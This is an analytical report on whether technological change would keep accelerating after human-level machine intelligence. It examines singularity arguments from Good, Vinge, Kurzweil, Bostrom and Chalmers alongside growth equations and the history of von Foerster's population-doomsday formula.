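# Whether technological change would keep accelerating after human-level machine intelligence, or slow only if civilisation collapses

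## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Technological change is growth in what people or machines can do with tools, techniques and organisation. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) counts language and double-entry bookkeeping as technologies, along with tractors and machine guns, because all of them are useful information that people can pass on. For most of human existence this stock of know-how grew too slowly for anyone to notice, but since the Industrial Revolution people in developed countries have seen it grow within their lifetimes.

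Transhumanists favour using technology to extend human abilities. Posthumanists, as the term is used here, expect minds or ways of life well beyond the human range. Some authors in both camps hold that technological change has been speeding up for most of history, that machines as able as people would speed it up further, and that little except a catastrophe would slow it. This view is usually called "the singularity", and the best-known sources of its ideas are the statistician I. J. Good, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

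Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. Some writers mean only that machines more intelligent than people appear, at whatever speed. Others mean that the future becomes impossible to predict. A few use the word for the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, which is close to the opposite of the view described above. Because the word is so ambiguous, it is safer to avoid it and examine each part of the claim separately.

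### Three claims in one

1. Human-level machine intelligence would raise the rate of technological change.
2. The rate would then keep rising.
3. Only the collapse of civilisation could bring it down.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. Suppose that technology, on some agreed index, improves by 2 per cent a year, and that human-level machines raise this to 20 per cent. If the rate then stays at 20 per cent, the index would double about every four years instead of every thirty-five. That would transform human life, but the rate would have risen only once. Now suppose that the rate climbs from 20 to 40 to 80 per cent over several decades, then falls to 5 because the machines have found most of what there was to find. The rate would have kept rising for a long time and then fallen without a collapse.

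Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. To find out whether machines would raise the rate of technological change, one can compare research done with their help to research done without it. Whether the rate would keep rising depends on whether each gain in ability makes the next one come sooner. The philosopher Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that defenders of runaway machine self-improvement have not given enough support to their assumptions about growth. To test whether only collapse could lower the rate, one has to examine each of the other possible causes of a slowdown.

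### Level, rate and acceleration

The level of technology is what people and machines can do at a given moment. Its rate of change is the percentage by which it grows in a year, and acceleration is a rise in that percentage over time. A quantity that grows by a constant 3 per cent a year increases by a larger amount each year. Some authors call this acceleration, but it does not count as acceleration here because the percentage does not rise.

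Four shapes of growth come up again and again. In the table every quantity starts at 1.

| Shape | Time 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Growth rate per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 100% throughout |
| Super-exponential | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 | rises from 100% to 500% |
| Singular (hyperbolic) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | rises from 20% to 100%; infinite level at time 6 |
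| Logistic, ceiling of 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 7.8 | falls from 82% to 22% |

The singular row looks the slowest for most of its length. Its formula is 6/(6 − t), so the level reaches 6 at time 5 and has no finite value at time 6. Singular growth is a special case of super-exponential growth, which can also stay finite at every date. The table's super-exponential row does so, with the level multiplying by 2, then 3, then 4.

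A single equation, which Sandberg discusses, covers several of these cases. Let X be the level of knowledge and let it grow at the speed

X′ = gX^φ

where g is a constant and φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is below 1, the percentage rate falls as knowledge accumulates. If φ is even slightly above 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth that accelerates for ever without reaching infinity needs a feedback that is just a little stronger than the exponential case, for instance X′ = (1 + log X)X. Square the logarithm and the equation becomes singular. The margin is thin, so small changes in an assumption about feedback can turn steady growth into an explosion on paper.

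In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, the economists Trammell and Korinek separate growth whose rate rises without bound from growth that reaches infinite output in finite time. They add that basic physics rules out both infinite output and endless exponential growth, but they take seriously a path that resembles one of these curves until production runs into limits such as land or energy. Sandberg treats an infinity in a growth equation as a sign that the equation has stopped applying, much as physicists treat the infinities in theories of gravity. So the claim that the rate would keep rising needs an end point before anyone can test it. The rate can't rise forever, but whether it would keep rising for fifty years, or until technology is a thousand times more capable, is an open question.

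The logistic curve, or S-curve, is the awkward one. Its equation is

X′ = r(K − X)X

where K is the ceiling and r a constant. Divide by X, and the percentage growth rate comes out as r(K − X). While X is tiny compared with K, that is almost the same as rK, a fixed number, and a fixed percentage rate is what makes growth exponential. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, a growth rate that began at 10 per cent has slipped only to about 9.9.

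A quantity that starts at 1 and at first doubles every period reaches 32 after five periods if it has no ceiling. With a ceiling of 1,000 it reaches 31.0, which is 3 per cent lower, and with a ceiling of a million the gap is far below a hundredth of 1 per cent. No measurement of technology is precise enough to detect such small differences. By the tenth period, however, the quantity with the ceiling of 1,000 has reached only 506, compared with 1,024 without a ceiling, and is about to flatten out.

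Real data allow the same disagreement. The physicist Theodore Modis fitted a logistic curve to a list of turning points in the history of life and culture, and concluded that the growth of complexity was about halfway through its course. According to Sandberg, Kurzweil replotted the same list and concluded that the rate of major shifts was doubling every decade. When one technology levels off, that is also weak evidence of a general slowdown, since another may take over from it. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, described the improvement of computer hardware this way, as a line along the tops of the curves of individual technologies.

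### Human level, collapse and plateau

Here, human-level machine intelligence means machines that can do every cognitive task, including research, at least as well and as cheaply as people. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, requires only that a machine be at least as intelligent as an average human. He has separate terms for machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human and for superintelligence, which is as far beyond that person in intelligence as that person is beyond a mouse. Average humans do not design computer chips, so a machine that only just met Chalmers's definition might add little to research. A brilliant machine that cost more to run than a team of scientists would not add much either.

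In this report, "collapse" means a large, lasting loss of population, organisation and technical capability. The term refers to a global collapse unless described as local. Bostrom observes that every collapse in the historical record has been local, with other societies carrying on. A local collapse can wreck a society without much changing the worldwide course of technology.

A plateau is a lasting halt, or near-halt, in technological progress without a collapse. Many outcomes are possible between a plateau and ever-faster change. The rate of progress could stop rising and hold steady, which would end acceleration without slowing anything. It could also fall from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, which would be a large slowdown even though technology would still be advancing. Bostrom gives reasons to doubt that humanity will settle on a permanent plateau not far above its present level. Even if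 he is right, the rate could still fall that far without a collapse, and such a fall would refute the claim that only collapse could bring it down.

### The missing yardstick

Technology has no unit of measurement, so researchers cannot add a vaccine to a sorting algorithm and compare the total with last year's. They measure something else and hope that it changes along with technology.

Economic output, as a measure of technological change, counts every innovation that raises production and, as Bostrom points out, weights each one by its economic importance. But output also grows when there are more workers or more machines of an old design, and it leaves out much of what people get for free. Economists usually use total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. This avoids the problem of counting extra workers and machines, but it includes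 any errors in measuring output, labour and capital. It can also rise because of a good harvest, without any new technique.

The performance of machines is easier to measure, for example as calculations per second for a given price, but the result depends on which machines are chosen. Kurzweil's charts of computing, communications and biotechnology typically show performance doubling every couple of years, which is growth of roughly 41 per cent a year. By Bostrom's figure, the world economy doubles in about twenty years, which is roughly 3.5 per cent a year. A measure based only on the fastest-moving fields will show fast change, but it will leave out housing, transport and most of what people spend their money on.

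Patents leave out inventions that firms keep secret or give away, and their number can jump when the law changes. Lists of milestones are even less reliable. According to the online forum LessWrong, supporters of the idea of accelerating change count more technological revolutions in the past 200 years than in the 20,000 years before, but the count depends on what qualifies as a revolution. Sandberg warns that recent periods have left more records, that events close to the present look more dramatic, and that a writer can easily choose events to fit a curve without meaning to. He mentions one equation for the dates of future leaps in human thought that is based on five data points. For the remote past, researchers often have to use population instead, although it does not follow technology directly and human biology limits how fast it can grow.

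The choice of period matters as much as the choice of stand-in for technological change. According to *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a report from the American grant-maker Coefficient Giving, output per head in the most advanced economies has grown at about 2 per cent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. The report also describes a great rise in growth rates over the past 10,000 years. Both statements can be true, but quoting only one can make the history of technology look either steady or explosive.

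### Ways to slow down without a collapse

Physics sets some limits on growth. Sandberg notes that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light would reach a volume that grows only with the cube of time, and any exponential eventually outgrows a cube. Knowledge needs less material than steel does, so its limit may be far higher, if it has one that matters. Much depends on whether the limits start to constrain growth soon or only after an enormous expansion.

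The difficulty of making discoveries may also grow faster than research effort. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, and Bostrom accepts that feedback from intelligence to further intelligence is therefore not enough by itself to produce an explosion. Chalmers describes how such feedback could fade if a 10 per cent gain in intelligence led to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation of machines, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even if this continued forever, the total gain would be only about 21 per cent. Chalmers thinks the gains are more likely to grow. Economists describe the balance between research effort and difficulty with two numbers, λ for how much additional simultaneous research effort speeds discovery and β for how quickly discoveries get harder.

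Bottlenecks, slow inputs that fast ones cannot replace, could also limit acceleration. If a drug takes five years of thinking and five years of trials in patients, machines that did all the thinking in an afternoon would cut its development from ten years to five. More intelligence would then save no more time unless it made the trials shorter or unnecessary. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, considers constraints on other inputs, regulation and the difficulty of the research itself as influences on growth. It treats how long an acceleration could last as a separate question.

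People could decide to slow technological change through laws, treaties or reluctance. Bostrom doubts that a decision to stop could hold, because enough people would have to want it, no country or underground group could continue in secret, and the policy would have to last for tens of thousands of years. Those are the conditions for a permanent plateau, and governments that halved the rate of change for fifty years would not have to meet them in full. Machines could also decide to slow down. Chalmers considers the possibility that they would conclude that building their own successors is against their interests.

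Finally, the inputs to research can shrink. A smaller population supplies fewer researchers, and governments or investors may spend less if results disappoint them. Machines that did research would make discovery depend less on the number of people, which is much of the reason for expecting them to speed up technological change. They would still need chips, electricity and funding.

The claim that only collapse could bring the rate down is false if even one of the five brakes works. A defender has to show that all five fail, and that they keep failing for as long as the claim is meant to hold. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has an 80 per cent chance of failing and that the five are independent. The chance that they all fail is then about 33 per cent. The true figure could be a good deal higher, because the brakes are not independent and machines able to get round one obstacle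 may well get round others. Chalmers makes a more qualified claim. He concludes that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", and his defeaters include disinclination and active prevention as well as disasters. The philosopher Prinz (2013) replied that this qualification matters, because the likelihood of the outcome then depends on the likelihood of the defeaters.

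## Arguments in transhumanist and posthumanist writing

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" after which human affairs could not continue as people had known them. Ulam described the idea in one sentence and did not argue for it. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes that sentence and observes that von Neumann was apparently thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman minds. According to Broderick (2012), the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein had already published a graph of the "curve of human achievement" in February 1952, showing four possible continuations.

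### The intelligence explosion

In 1965 I. J. Good gave a reason why machines might change the pace of technological progress. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before 2000.

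This is a strong reason to expect that such a machine would speed up technological change, since it would do research better than anyone now doing it, but a weaker reason to expect the rate to keep rising. "Better" could mean 50 per cent better or half a per cent, and the next design could take a week or a decade. Good's reasoning holds in all of these cases, including the one Chalmers describes, in which each generation gains half as much as the last. Good also starts from a machine far above the human level. A machine that only matched a skilled engineer would have no advantage at first, unless it were cheaper, faster or easier to copy.

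Vinge argued that when minds greater than human drive progress, it will be much faster and will include the creation of still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". His main support is an analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt to a new problem no faster than natural selection works, while people can try out solutions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speed would open up a comparable gap between themselves and people.

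The analogy with human evolution supports a jump in the rate of progress. When people evolved, a faster way of solving problems replaced a slower one, and on this view that is about to happen again. But two jumps would not show that progress will keep accelerating. To support continued acceleration, Vinge says only that "there seems no reason" why progress would not produce ever more intelligent minds, and the growing difficulty of discovery is a possible reason.

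He also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He doubted that running a dog's mind at high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight. If people have a similar limit, a fast human-level machine could work out everything human thought is capable of and then stall, unless that included how to build a better mind.

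Bostrom's version of the argument does not need machines cleverer than people. It assumes that scanners and computers become good enough to run a copy of a particular human brain as software, which he calls uploading. Copying the software might take minutes or hours, whereas raising and training a new scientist takes decades. The number of skilled workers could then grow as fast as the supply of computers to run them, and better algorithms would let each worker think faster. This is the strongest argument in this literature that human-level machines would by themselves raise the rate of change. Whether the rate would keep rising depends on the supply of computers, which Bostrom identifies as the limiting resource, and on λ, since twice as many researchers may not discover twice as much.

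### Where "unless collapse" comes from

An early version of the exception for civilisational collapse appears in the afterword to Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*. Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, quotes Vinge telling his readers that they would understand the singularity by living through it, "If we don't have that general war". In the novel, a plague war at the turn of the millennium delays progress, but the singularity still arrives shortly after 2210.

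In his talks, Vinge regularly qualified his prediction of a singularity by setting aside catastrophes. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) called it "the most likely of the non-disasters". That September he called it "not at all a sure thing" but still the most likely non-catastrophic scenario. Vinge (2007) used almost the same words in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. Vinge (2010) repeated them and kept to his original dates, saying he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

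Vinge's description of the singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome is a much weaker claim than that only a catastrophe could prevent it. Vinge gave no figures, but as an illustration, if catastrophe has a 40 per cent chance, the singularity 25, failed software 20 and a peaceful levelling-off 15, the singularity is the most likely outcome without a catastrophe. Even if no catastrophe happens, however, its chance is 25 out of 60, or about 42 per cent.

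Vinge described several ways technology might level off while civilisation survived, the first in his 1993 essay. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which would leave the computers of the time as much as ten orders of magnitude short. If that minority was right, Vinge wrote, designers would fail to automate their increasingly complex work and hardware would stop improving. People would probably see the result as a golden age, but it would also be "an end of progress". He took this idea from the biologist Gunther Stent, who had predicted such an end in 1969.

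At the USENIX conference in April 2005, Vinge advised an audience of programmers not to "buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated", and then described three possible outcomes of exponential growth. It can end in a catastrophic collapse, for instance if some event destroyed the semiconductor chips on which almost everything now depends. It can level off because software becomes too complex to manage. Vinge's half-joking rule for this case was that the most a software system can achieve rises with the logarithm of its hardware's power. Growth can also last long enough for people to create their successors.

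Under this rule, if hardware doubles every two years, its logarithm rises by a fixed amount every two years, and so does the effectiveness of the software. A one-unit gain is an increase of 10 per cent from 10 units, but only 1 per cent from 100. The percentage growth rate of effectiveness therefore falls towards zero, even if hardware keeps doubling and civilisation does not collapse.

Vinge's 2007 talk gives the fullest account. In what he called the Age of Failed Dreams, large software projects fail one after another, so customers stop paying for more powerful chips and manufacturers slow down. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, then breaks down without reaching any physical barrier. Research into materials stagnates because it relied on better computers. Vinge thought this could lead to a return to nuclear confrontation, a long golden age in which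 the population declines peacefully and everyone enjoys a high standard of living, or a series of disasters and recoveries that he called the Wheel of Time. He found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the golden age because great disasters happen sooner or later even with the best planning.

That preference is the closest he came to saying that only collapse could stop technological change. He thought a peaceful plateau was possible but doubted that it would last. In the talk he was also imagining alternatives to the outcome he still thought most likely, so it should not be read as a change of mind.

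Vinge was firmer about deliberate restraint. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a strong economic or military advantage that outlawing these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Like the clause about war, this argument concerns whether superhuman machines will arrive, not what might slow technology afterwards. He also held that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm. That view gives him no grounds for predicting that technology will then keep accelerating, or that only a collapse could slow it.

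### Arguments from trend curves

Kurzweil reached a similar forecast from a different argument. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that technology improves exponentially, and he supports it with his charts of computing and other fast-moving fields. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects a machine that can "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029. By 2045, he says, people will have merged with such machines and multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold. In 2010 he rated his own forecasts 86 per cent accurate, though some independent estimates were much lower. Bostrom notes that Kurzweil's singularity is more gradual than Vinge's, since it involves steady acceleration across technology in general and does not require a sudden runaway.

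A billionfold increase is about thirty doublings. They would have to come every sixteen months if counted from 2005, when Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, or about every six and a half months if counted from 2029. Only a shrinking doubling time would support the claim that the rate keeps rising.

Kurzweil's law depends on one S-curve taking over from another. Vinge made the same assumption in a 1995 lecture that Broderick reports, where he called fast-moving technologies "a superposition of saturating curves". One of his examples shows how soon a single curve can reach its limit. The number of Internet nodes was then growing by 30 per cent a month, and by Broderick's account Vinge thought this could continue for a long time. At that rate, a network of a million nodes would have about 7 trillion after five years, more than a thousand for every person on Earth.

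A succession of S-curves can keep growth going, but whether growth accelerates depends on how long each curve takes. Suppose that each new technology improves performance tenfold and that the first takes ten years to do so. If every successor also takes ten years, performance grows at a steady 26 per cent a year. If each takes a tenth less time than the one before, infinitely many fit into a century, and performance grows without limit within that time. If each takes a tenth longer, growth falls to about 9 per cent a year after ten replacements and keeps falling, even though every technology has a successor and performance has no ceiling. So the fact that new technologies have always replaced old ones does not show that the growth rate will rise, or even hold steady.

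Broderick calls *The Spike*, first published in 1997, the first book about the singularity. In it, he says that extending a curve into the future is "nothing but guesswork and faith". He suspects that people fit exponentials to their data partly because an exponential is the simplest thing to try after a straight line. He provisionally rates the rising curve of scientific achievement at five on a ten-point scale of "bogosity", where the flat-Earth theory scores ten.

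Broderick is less careful with one of his own examples, the record for the largest known prime number. The record had 909,525 digits in January 1998 and more than two million in June 1999, so the number of digits slightly more than doubled in about a year and a half. Broderick prefers to measure the size of the number itself, which by his reckoning doubled every eleven seconds on average. The rate of progress therefore depends on the measure chosen. Part of the gain also came from a project that pooled volunteers' computers, and adding machines is different from improving them.

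The boldest argument in the book comes from the systems expert Dan Clemmensen. He argued that new tools such as the printing press and the computer let human minds do more, and that each one raises the rate of exponential growth. The next step would let people and machines produce further steps in rapid succession, making growth "hyper-exponential". This supports the second claim directly, although Clemmensen called his mathematics an analogy. He expected the change before May 2006, with most of it coming in the final year. That makes the idea hard to test, because a decade of little change would not be evidence against it. He thought that soon afterwards "everything that can be known, will be known". If he was right, discovery would end without a collapse, and hyper-exponential growth would make it end sooner.

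Bostrom argues against Kurzweil that present trends may not last another four decades, and that Kurzweil's charts leave out the slower-moving fields. He adds that if progress has been exponential, it should be vastly faster now than in the remote past, and it is far from clear whether it is. For this last point he cites the historian Vaclav Smil, who considers the 1880s the most innovative decade in history.

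Kurzweil could answer that an exponential keeps the same percentage rate throughout, so the present need not stand out. Smil's judgement would still count against him, because if inventors added more in the 1880s than in any decade since, whether in absolute terms or relative to what already existed, then the percentage rate has fallen from its peak, and no collapse caused the fall. But this is one historian's opinion about something nobody can measure well, and Smil also regards the past six generations as the period of fastest change in 5,000 years of recorded history.

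Bostrom adds that the expected date has receded by about a year every year. Good, writing in 1965, expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000; Vinge, in 1993, expected superhuman intelligence by 2023; Kurzweil, in 2005, expected the singularity by 2045. This pattern is a reason to distrust the dates, but it has little bearing on what such machines would do once built.

### Objections from inside the movement

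Some of the sharpest criticism came from other transhumanists and from science-fiction writers who admired Vinge. One objection, from 1998, is that adding a "resistive term" to the equation removes the singularity, and that such a term always exists in the real world.

The mathematics bears this out up to a point. If the level of technology X grows at the speed X′ = gX², it reaches infinity at a finite date. Now subtract a resistance that grows with the cube of X:

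X′ = gX² − cX³

X then levels off at a ceiling of K = g/c. Its percentage growth rate is cX(K − X), which rises until X is half of K and then falls. With a ceiling of 1,000 and a peak rate of 100 per cent, the rates are as follows.

| Level of technology (X) | 10 | 100 | 500 | 900 | 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 4% | 36% | 100% | 36% | 4% |

Anyone living through the first half of this history would see the rate climb from 4 to 100 per cent and might well conclude that only a disaster could bring it down. If one subtracts a weaker resistance, cX instead of cX³, growth that starts from a level above c/g still reaches infinity at a finite date. The objection therefore requires resistance that grows faster than the feedback it opposes, and the critics gave no evidence that it does.

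Long before he compiled his list of nine, Sandberg distinguished three meanings of "singularity": the transcension, in which people change into something beyond present understanding; the prediction horizon; and the inflection point, where progress begins to slow. Anyone who uses the word in the third sense expects a slowdown. On a simple logistic curve, the absolute yearly gain is largest at the inflection point, but by then the percentage growth rate has been falling for a long time. Sandberg considered the transcension the most dangerous of the three ideas because people who believe in it tend to stop asking what would happen next.

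Other critics noted that computers had made engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the design work had grown harder at the same time. One economist objected that cheaper thinking, like any other fall in costs, raises output once but leaves the growth rate unchanged. This is convincing if the thinking goes only into ordinary production, but output may rise more than once if it also goes into research, especially into designing better machines.

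Another of these writers noticed that the evidence cited for a coming explosion had changed over the years. Futurists had pointed first to population growth, then to energy use, then to expansion into space and finally to computing power, and the first two had slowed by the time attention moved on. He suspected that people find a quantity most exciting just before it peaks. A middle position was to accept the first claim but doubt the second, and to predict a "surge" with no singularity. On this view, very fast minds would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and firms, so change would become much faster without accelerating out of control.

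### Bostrom's case against a plateau

*The Future of Humanity* gives the fullest argument for expecting that technological progress will not simply stop. The argument rests on what Bostrom calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. Under this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide, unless research and development effectively cease. He compares the possible capabilities to a large but finite box, and research to sand that someone pours into it. The person's aim affects which corners fill first, but the whole box fills if the pouring continues. The conjecture would be false if some capability stayed out of reach however long people worked on it, or if people could have developed some technology but never did.

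Bostrom sorts possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Recurrent collapse resembles Vinge's Wheel of Time, but Bostrom finds it less plausible than Vinge did. The cause of the collapses would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but never strong enough to kill everyone. The cycle is also likely to end eventually. If each round has a 5 per cent chance of leading to extinction or a lasting escape, the cycle has about an 8 per cent chance of continuing beyond fifty rounds.

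Bostrom considers three explanations for the plateau. The first is that the laws of physics forbid going much further, and he replies that they appear to allow technologies far beyond the present ones. The second is that the technologies are too difficult. He answers that if the difficulty lies only in the number of steps, and each step is feasible, the technologies will merely take a long time to develop. Progress would be blocked permanently only if every route required systems so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build them by trial and error or test their parts separately. Such barriers would have to stop biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence.

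The third explanation is that humanity decides to stop developing technology. A permanent halt would need wide support and would have to apply worldwide for tens of thousands of years. Bostrom adds that whatever brings the halt about must not itself transform the human condition, because a world that enforced the ban with mind control or total surveillance might already count as posthuman.

These conditions are demanding, and Bostrom has good grounds for thinking a plateau not far above today's level unlikely. He is more open to one kind of plateau than to the others, in which a very stable political system with greatly increased powers of surveillance could choose to preserve the status quo. This possibility makes a plateau somewhat more durable than a cycle of collapses.

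### The level reached and the speed of getting there

All of this concerns how far technology will eventually go and leaves open how fast. Bostrom himself says, when he discusses difficulty, that timescales are not his concern. He answers that hard problems only make progress take longer, which concedes that the rate could fall. If people each century obtained half of the capabilities they still lacked, they would have 50 per cent of them after one century, 75 after two and 87.5 after three, and would eventually come as close to the full set as one likes. This fits the conjecture, even though every century after the first adds half as much as the one before.

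The same holds for the posthuman future that Bostrom thinks likely in the long run if humanity survives. By a posthuman condition he means a radical change in human life through technological or economic development, whether or not human biology changes. He describes two paths to it, an abrupt singularity and gradual development. If growth merely continued at the pace of the half-century before he wrote, the world would be almost fifty times richer by 2100. A posthumanist therefore needs to believe only that development will continue for long enough, not that it will accelerate. As Bostrom says, the belief that a posthuman condition will arrive within decades is a separate one.

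The conjecture also creates a difficulty for the view that only collapse could slow technological change. If the number of important basic capabilities is finite and research eventually achieves them all, there will be none left to find. People or machines could still refine what they had, build more of it and spread it through space, but growth in their basic capabilities would end because research had succeeded. This could be very far in the future, but faster research would bring it closer. If the remaining discoveries would take 10,000 years at today's pace, machines that worked a thousand times faster would make them in ten.

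## Long-run records of population, output and milestones

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published an equation under which world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, had fitted it to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s. Population is the longest record that bears on technology. For most of history better techniques fed more people instead of making each person richer, so population growth is indirect evidence that techniques were improving.

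Biologists commonly assume that crowding slows growth, as it does in the logistic curve. The three authors suspected that people are different, because they communicate and can join forces against nature, so that a larger population might survive better than a small one. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population N:

growth rate = aN^(1/k)

The solution of this equation is

N = K/τ^k

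where τ (tau) is the number of years left until the date at which N becomes infinite. The best fit put that date at 2026.87, with K at 179 billion and k at 0.99, and the formula typically missed the historical estimates by about 7 per cent. Since k is so close to 1, the growth rate is almost proportional to the population. In the equation X′ = gX^φ, that corresponds to a φ of about 2. Each doubling takes about half the time that remains: 33 years when 66 are left, then 17, then 8.

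The date had a margin of five and a half years either way, so naming a day was partly a joke. The chosen day would be von Foerster's 115th birthday, as Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* points out. Von Foerster and his colleagues also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30, from the evidence available in their times. Extended backwards, the formula gives a believable 200,000 people a million years ago, but puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

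For the middle of 2024, τ is 2.37 years, so the formula gives a population of 179 billion / 2.37^0.99, or 76 billion. The United Nations (2024) put the actual population that year at 8.2 billion.

| Middle of year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2024 | 76 | 8.2 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.2 |

The last population figure is the projection in the US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026).

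For three decades the formula's predictions of world population were too low. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the formula was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and population fell below its predictions only from about 1993.

By then the acceleration had been over for thirty years. The growth rate peaked at just over 2 per cent a year in 1963 and was below 1 per cent by 2020 (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*). The formula gives 1.6 per cent for 1963 and more than 15 per cent for 2020. Because growth in the 1960s was faster than the formula predicted, the population rose so far above the predicted level that the prediction took decades to catch up. Comparing only the levels would therefore have made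 the forecast look successful long after growth had begun to slow.

### Why population growth slowed

Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, told the Austrian press that falling mortality, especially among children, had driven the rapid population growth of recent centuries. Once few children die, saving more of them adds little to growth. Biology also limits how many children a woman can have, so he thinks nobody could have expected the formula to work as a forecast.

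People then chose smaller families. Von Foerster and his colleagues had called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the average family to slightly more than two children, for example by taxing larger ones. Some governments pressed couples to have fewer children, but people almost everywhere now want about two, according to surveys that Ediev cites. The average fell from four children per woman in the mid-1970s to about 2.2, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*. The population is still growing because the large generations born earlier have reached childbearing age and people live longer. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and the Census Bureau expects one of 10.6 billion in 2092.

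A super-exponential growth trend that had roughly held for many centuries ended while most people were becoming richer and healthier. No worldwide famine, war or plague brought the growth rate down, so such a trend can end without collapse.

The slowdown in population growth is weaker evidence about technology. Population stopped being a good stand-in for technology at about the time its growth slowed, because new techniques began to make people richer instead of more numerous. Contraception and modern medicine, which are themselves technologies, also helped to slow population growth. But growth in world output slowed too. The historian Angus Maddison estimated that output grew by nearly 5 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973, faster than in any earlier period, and by about 3 per cent a year over the following three decades. Part of that fall reflects slower growth in the workforce and the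 end of post-war rebuilding, so it does not measure a slowdown in invention.

The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that a hyperbola can fit a process closely until it nears a limit. He also shows, in his analysis of AI, that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the time needed for each round of feedback shrinks towards zero. Human generations can't shrink like that. By 2010, von Foerster's formula required the population to double in less than nine years, which is too soon for a newborn to have children.

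In a recent piece in *Science*, summarised by the Tiroler Tageszeitung, the economist Javier Birchenall says von Foerster mistook a temporary demographic change for a timeless law. He extends the warning to AI, saying that present rates of progress may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration.

### More people, more ideas

Ediev thinks the formula may nevertheless have captured a real feedback, in which more people produce more knowledge, which keeps more people alive. The economist Michael Kremer (1993) built a model of it in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. Its simplest version has three parts. Each person has the same chance of inventing something that everyone can then use, so the growth rate of technology A is proportional to the population:

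A′/A = gN

Output is AN^α, where α is less than 1 because the amount of land is fixed and each extra worker adds less than the one before. Finally, when income rises above subsistence, the population grows until it has eaten up the gain. A 1 per cent improvement in technology then supports a population larger by 1/(1 − α) per cent, or 3 per cent if α is two-thirds. Put together, these give

N′/N = gN/(1 − α)

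The population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which is von Foerster's formula with k equal to 1. In his fuller model, Kremer also allowed for families having fewer children once they become rich enough, so population growth eventually slows.

Kremer compared this with estimates of world population going back a million years and found, as Ord summarises it, that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the population at the time. The match is loose. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose figures Kremer used for the period after 10,000 BC, estimated the world population at 50 million in 1000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 265 million in AD 1000. Growth therefore averaged 0.12 per cent a year in the first millennium and 0.04 per cent in the second, whereas the model predicts faster growth in the second because the population was much larger.

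His second test used a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several populations off from one another. They had started with similar technology, so if more people produce more ideas, the largest land masses should have advanced furthest. By 1500 the order matched the model's prediction. Eurasia and Africa together had almost 5 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. Tasmania, smaller still, had some of the simplest technology ever recorded. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, had died out thousands of years before Europeans arrived.

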